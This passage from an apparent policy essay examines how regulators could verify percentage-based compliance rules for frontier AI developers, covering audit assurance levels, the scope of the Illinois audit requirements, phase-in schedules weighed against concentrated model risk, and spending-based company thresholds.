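Suppose the logs assign 100 units a day to the four models, while the bills and the records for the developer's own chips add up to 118. Some of the other 18 units may be failed jobs or maintenance, but if all 18 belong to an unlisted, non-compliant model, the real compliance share is 40 out of 118, or 34 percent. A rule could treat any unexplained compute as non-compliant, which would give developers a reason to keep complete records. For audits in general, Brundage and colleagues similarly propose that auditors draw adverse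 conclusions when a company refuses access without adequate justification.

Reconciled records would still have limits. Disabling a safety feature barely changes how much compute a model uses. An employee could also carry F's weights out of the building on a USB stick, and F would then run on someone else's chips and appear only in their records, if at all.

### How much an audit can establish

Brundage and colleagues divide audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by how much confidence they justify. The costs are their loose estimates. The last column applies the levels to verifying a base, which Brundage and colleagues don't discuss.

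| Level | Duration and cost | Relevant access | What it could establish about a base |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | One system, some internal information and the company's own statements | Whether a listed system broadly fits its description |
| AAL-2 | Months; $1 million or more | Compute allocation records, samples of training logs and staff interviews | Whether the sampled records support the company's figures |
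| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, detailed compute accounting and continuous monitoring | Whether a major training run is missing |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Whether the company is hiding even fairly small runs |

At AAL-2, auditors can see how a company allocated its compute but can't detect undisclosed training runs or "shadow" systems. They assume that the areas they sample are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving them. This may be good enough to check a safety procedure, but it is a weak basis for a percentage, since a company that wants a smaller base would hide the systems the auditor doesn't sample.

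Checking a percentage of all compute would therefore require something close to AAL-3. In January 2026, only AAL-1 was achievable, and Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to be achievable by the middle of the year. They considered AAL-3 very difficult at best, but thought it might be ready by early 2027, and AAL-4 by late 2027, if significant investment began soon.

A regulator might accept less certainty. If the developer reports 50 compliant units out of 100 and has hidden two more non-compliant ones, its true share is about 49 percent, and the one-point difference hardly matters for safety. A count of servers would also be easier to verify than a count of operations, because an inspector can visit a data centre, provided the inspector knows it exists.

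Several million dollars a year is a small expense for a company that makes billions. The shortage of people is more serious. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time for the specialised non-profits and government institutes that evaluate frontier AI. Apollo Research, one of the best-known of these organisations, had about 15 to 20 staff.

### What the Illinois audits cover

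The annual audits that Illinois will require from 2028 have a different purpose. According to DLA Piper (2026), they cover compliance with the part of the law on frontier AI frameworks. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes them more broadly, as covering the developer's obligations under the act. The engrossed text supports the narrower reading, because it limits the audit to the section containing the duties on frameworks, transparency reports and internal risk assessments. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection are in other sections.

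The auditor must say whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess its internal controls. None of this requires adding up the developer's models or compute. Developers also file a separate disclosure statement each year, which identifies the company, its offices, main owners and contacts, but not its models.

An Illinois auditor could still see some of the same records. The text grants access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, which could include compute records if it was unclear whether a model had passed the 10^26 threshold. A developer could also promise a full model inventory in its framework, and the auditor would then check whether it had kept that promise.

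Illinois has no percentage requirement, so its audits don't need to verify a base. If a legislature added a percentage to the Illinois law, it couldn't rely on the existing audits to enforce it.

The auditor's independence would also matter more under a percentage rule. In Illinois, the developer and the auditor can't have a financial interest in each other, and payment can't depend on the result, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. Brundage and colleagues consider rules like these insufficient, because an auditor may hope for next year's contract. When a company is at 49 percent and needs 50, accepting a slightly smaller base would be enough to satisfy the client.

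The penalties are modest too. A developer that does not get the required audit faces a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The first fine is no more than the estimated cost of an AAL-2 audit.

### Do percentages suit frontier AI?

The shortage of auditors is one of the better arguments for a phase-in. Suppose 60 AI systems need a thorough audit and auditors can complete only 20 a year. A schedule of 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent would require 15 audits in the first year and give auditors until the fourth year to reach 60. A single early deadline would require all 60 at once. Brundage and colleagues warn that if a mandate covers too much, demand can encourage auditors to "churn out" poor work.

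Another argument is that some of the safeguards are untested at scale. NHTSA lowered the first step for advanced air bags partly for this reason. By the same reasoning, an AI developer might do better to try a new safeguard on M before relying on it for F.

An abrupt deadline may also drive companies out of a market. Ford talked about selling its combustion cars outside the UK, and carmakers warned that they might disable event data recorders. The idea that AI developers would behave similarly is an inference, but a company that can't fix F in time could withdraw it from one state or country and keep running it elsewhere. Small companies may have fewer options. Brundage and colleagues note that startups without the capacity for even a basic audit might give up on launching their products.

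The argument against percentage requirements is that one non-compliant system may pose most of the danger. Suppose none of the four models complies yet, and together they pose 100 units of danger a year. The table shows the total danger that remains over four years in two cases. In the first, F accounts for 90 units a year, M for 8, and S1 and S2 for 1 each. In the second, each model accounts for 25.

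| Schedule | Total if F is the main danger | Total if danger is equal |
|---|---|---|
| One model a year, cheapest first (S2, S1, M, F) | 287 | 150 |
| One model a year, riskiest first (F, M, S1, S2) | 13 | 150 |
| All models at the start of the third year | 200 | 200 |
| All models at the start of the fourth year | 300 | 300 |

The first two schedules both bring 25, 50, 75 and then 100 percent of models into compliance. If F is the main danger, the cheapest-first version is barely better than bringing every model into compliance at once in the fourth year. If all the models are equally dangerous, the percentage schedule is better than either fixed date. The dispute is therefore largely about how unevenly danger is spread across models, which nobody can yet measure well.

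The shortage of auditors is a reason to spread audits over time, but the schedule doesn't have to use a percentage. The first 15 audits could cover the 15 riskiest systems instead of the 15 that are easiest to audit. Ranking systems by risk is also easier than weighting their output by risk, because the order stays the same whether F is ten or a thousand times as dangerous as M. A regulator could still rank systems wrongly, and developers would lobby for a lower place on the list.

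Untested safeguards are a stronger reason for caution, since the riskiest model may be the one that nobody knows how to fix. Suppose F's safeguards won't be ready until the third year. If the developer converts M first, then S1, F and S2, the total danger is 184, which is far more than 13 but still much less than 287. A regulator could instead order the developer to stop using F until it complies. That would remove the danger from F at once, but it would also make the developer more tempted to leave the jurisdiction. If F moved abroad, a pandemic that it helped to cause would still spread across the border.

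Percentages look more reasonable for servers, but if every server holds a copy of F's weights, protecting 75 percent of them achieves little, because a thief needs only one that isn't secure. The developer could instead run F only on servers it has already secured and use the others for less dangerous models. This would protect F from the first year, although F could serve fewer customers until the developer secured more servers.

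### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that frontier AI laws should cover large developers, regardless of which models they have. Their sample text would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. Including planned spending would bring in a well-funded new company before it had a full year of accounts.

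A covered company might have to report regularly on major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any model that it trains, stores or deploys. It would also report major decisions between regular reports. No duty would depend on whether an update counted as a new model, so nobody would have to decide, and the company would gain nothing by splitting one model into three or merging two into one.

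Ball and Ramakrishnan's main example of the problem with model thresholds is OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from September 2024. A much smaller version, o1-mini, could outperform many frontier models in coding and mathematics, yet it almost certainly used less training compute than the 10^26 threshold in a California bill of that year. They also point to dangers that don't come from any model's properties, such as a company failing to protect a powerful algorithm from foreign spies or to vet new employees.

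Brundage and colleagues also treat the whole company as the most important level for an audit. Ball and Ramakrishnan are among that paper's many co-authors, so it isn't independent support.

The obvious way to evade a spending threshold is to split the company, so that a developer that spends $1.5 billion becomes three companies that spend $500 million each. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to deal with this. Courts can "pierce the veil", which means ignoring the legal separation between a company and its owners, and banking regulators look at whether companies are under common control. They add that so few companies are at the frontier that evasion would be easy to spot.

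This is a convincing answer to splitting, but a less convincing one to creative accounting within one company. A developer that spends $1.1 billion on research could call $150 million of it product engineering and drop below the threshold. Such relabelling works only for companies near the threshold, since one that spends $10 billion would have to relabel 90 percent of its research. Under a percentage rule, by contrast, even the largest developer can benefit from relabelling a little.

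Company-based regulation also determines only who must comply. A legislature could still require the covered companies to secure 25 percent of their servers in the first year, and those companies could still manipulate the total from which the percentage is calculated. State laws in California and Illinois already mix company-based and model-based regulation, since they use a model's training compute to decide which companies are covered but place broad duties on the company. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider such a mixture a sensible intermediate step.

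They are most concerned by the objection that dangerous abilities may spread to companies below the threshold. A small firm might spend $50 million on a model that can help someone make a biological weapon, and a $1 billion trigger would not cover the firm. They admit that they have no very good answer. If only a few such firms existed, a separate company-based law might work. Otherwise governments might have to restrict who can possess powerful models, which would threaten personal liberty, or invest heavily in making infrastructure harder to attack. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly acknowledges that smaller companies and models behind the frontier may pose the same risk, and that further legislation may then be necessary.
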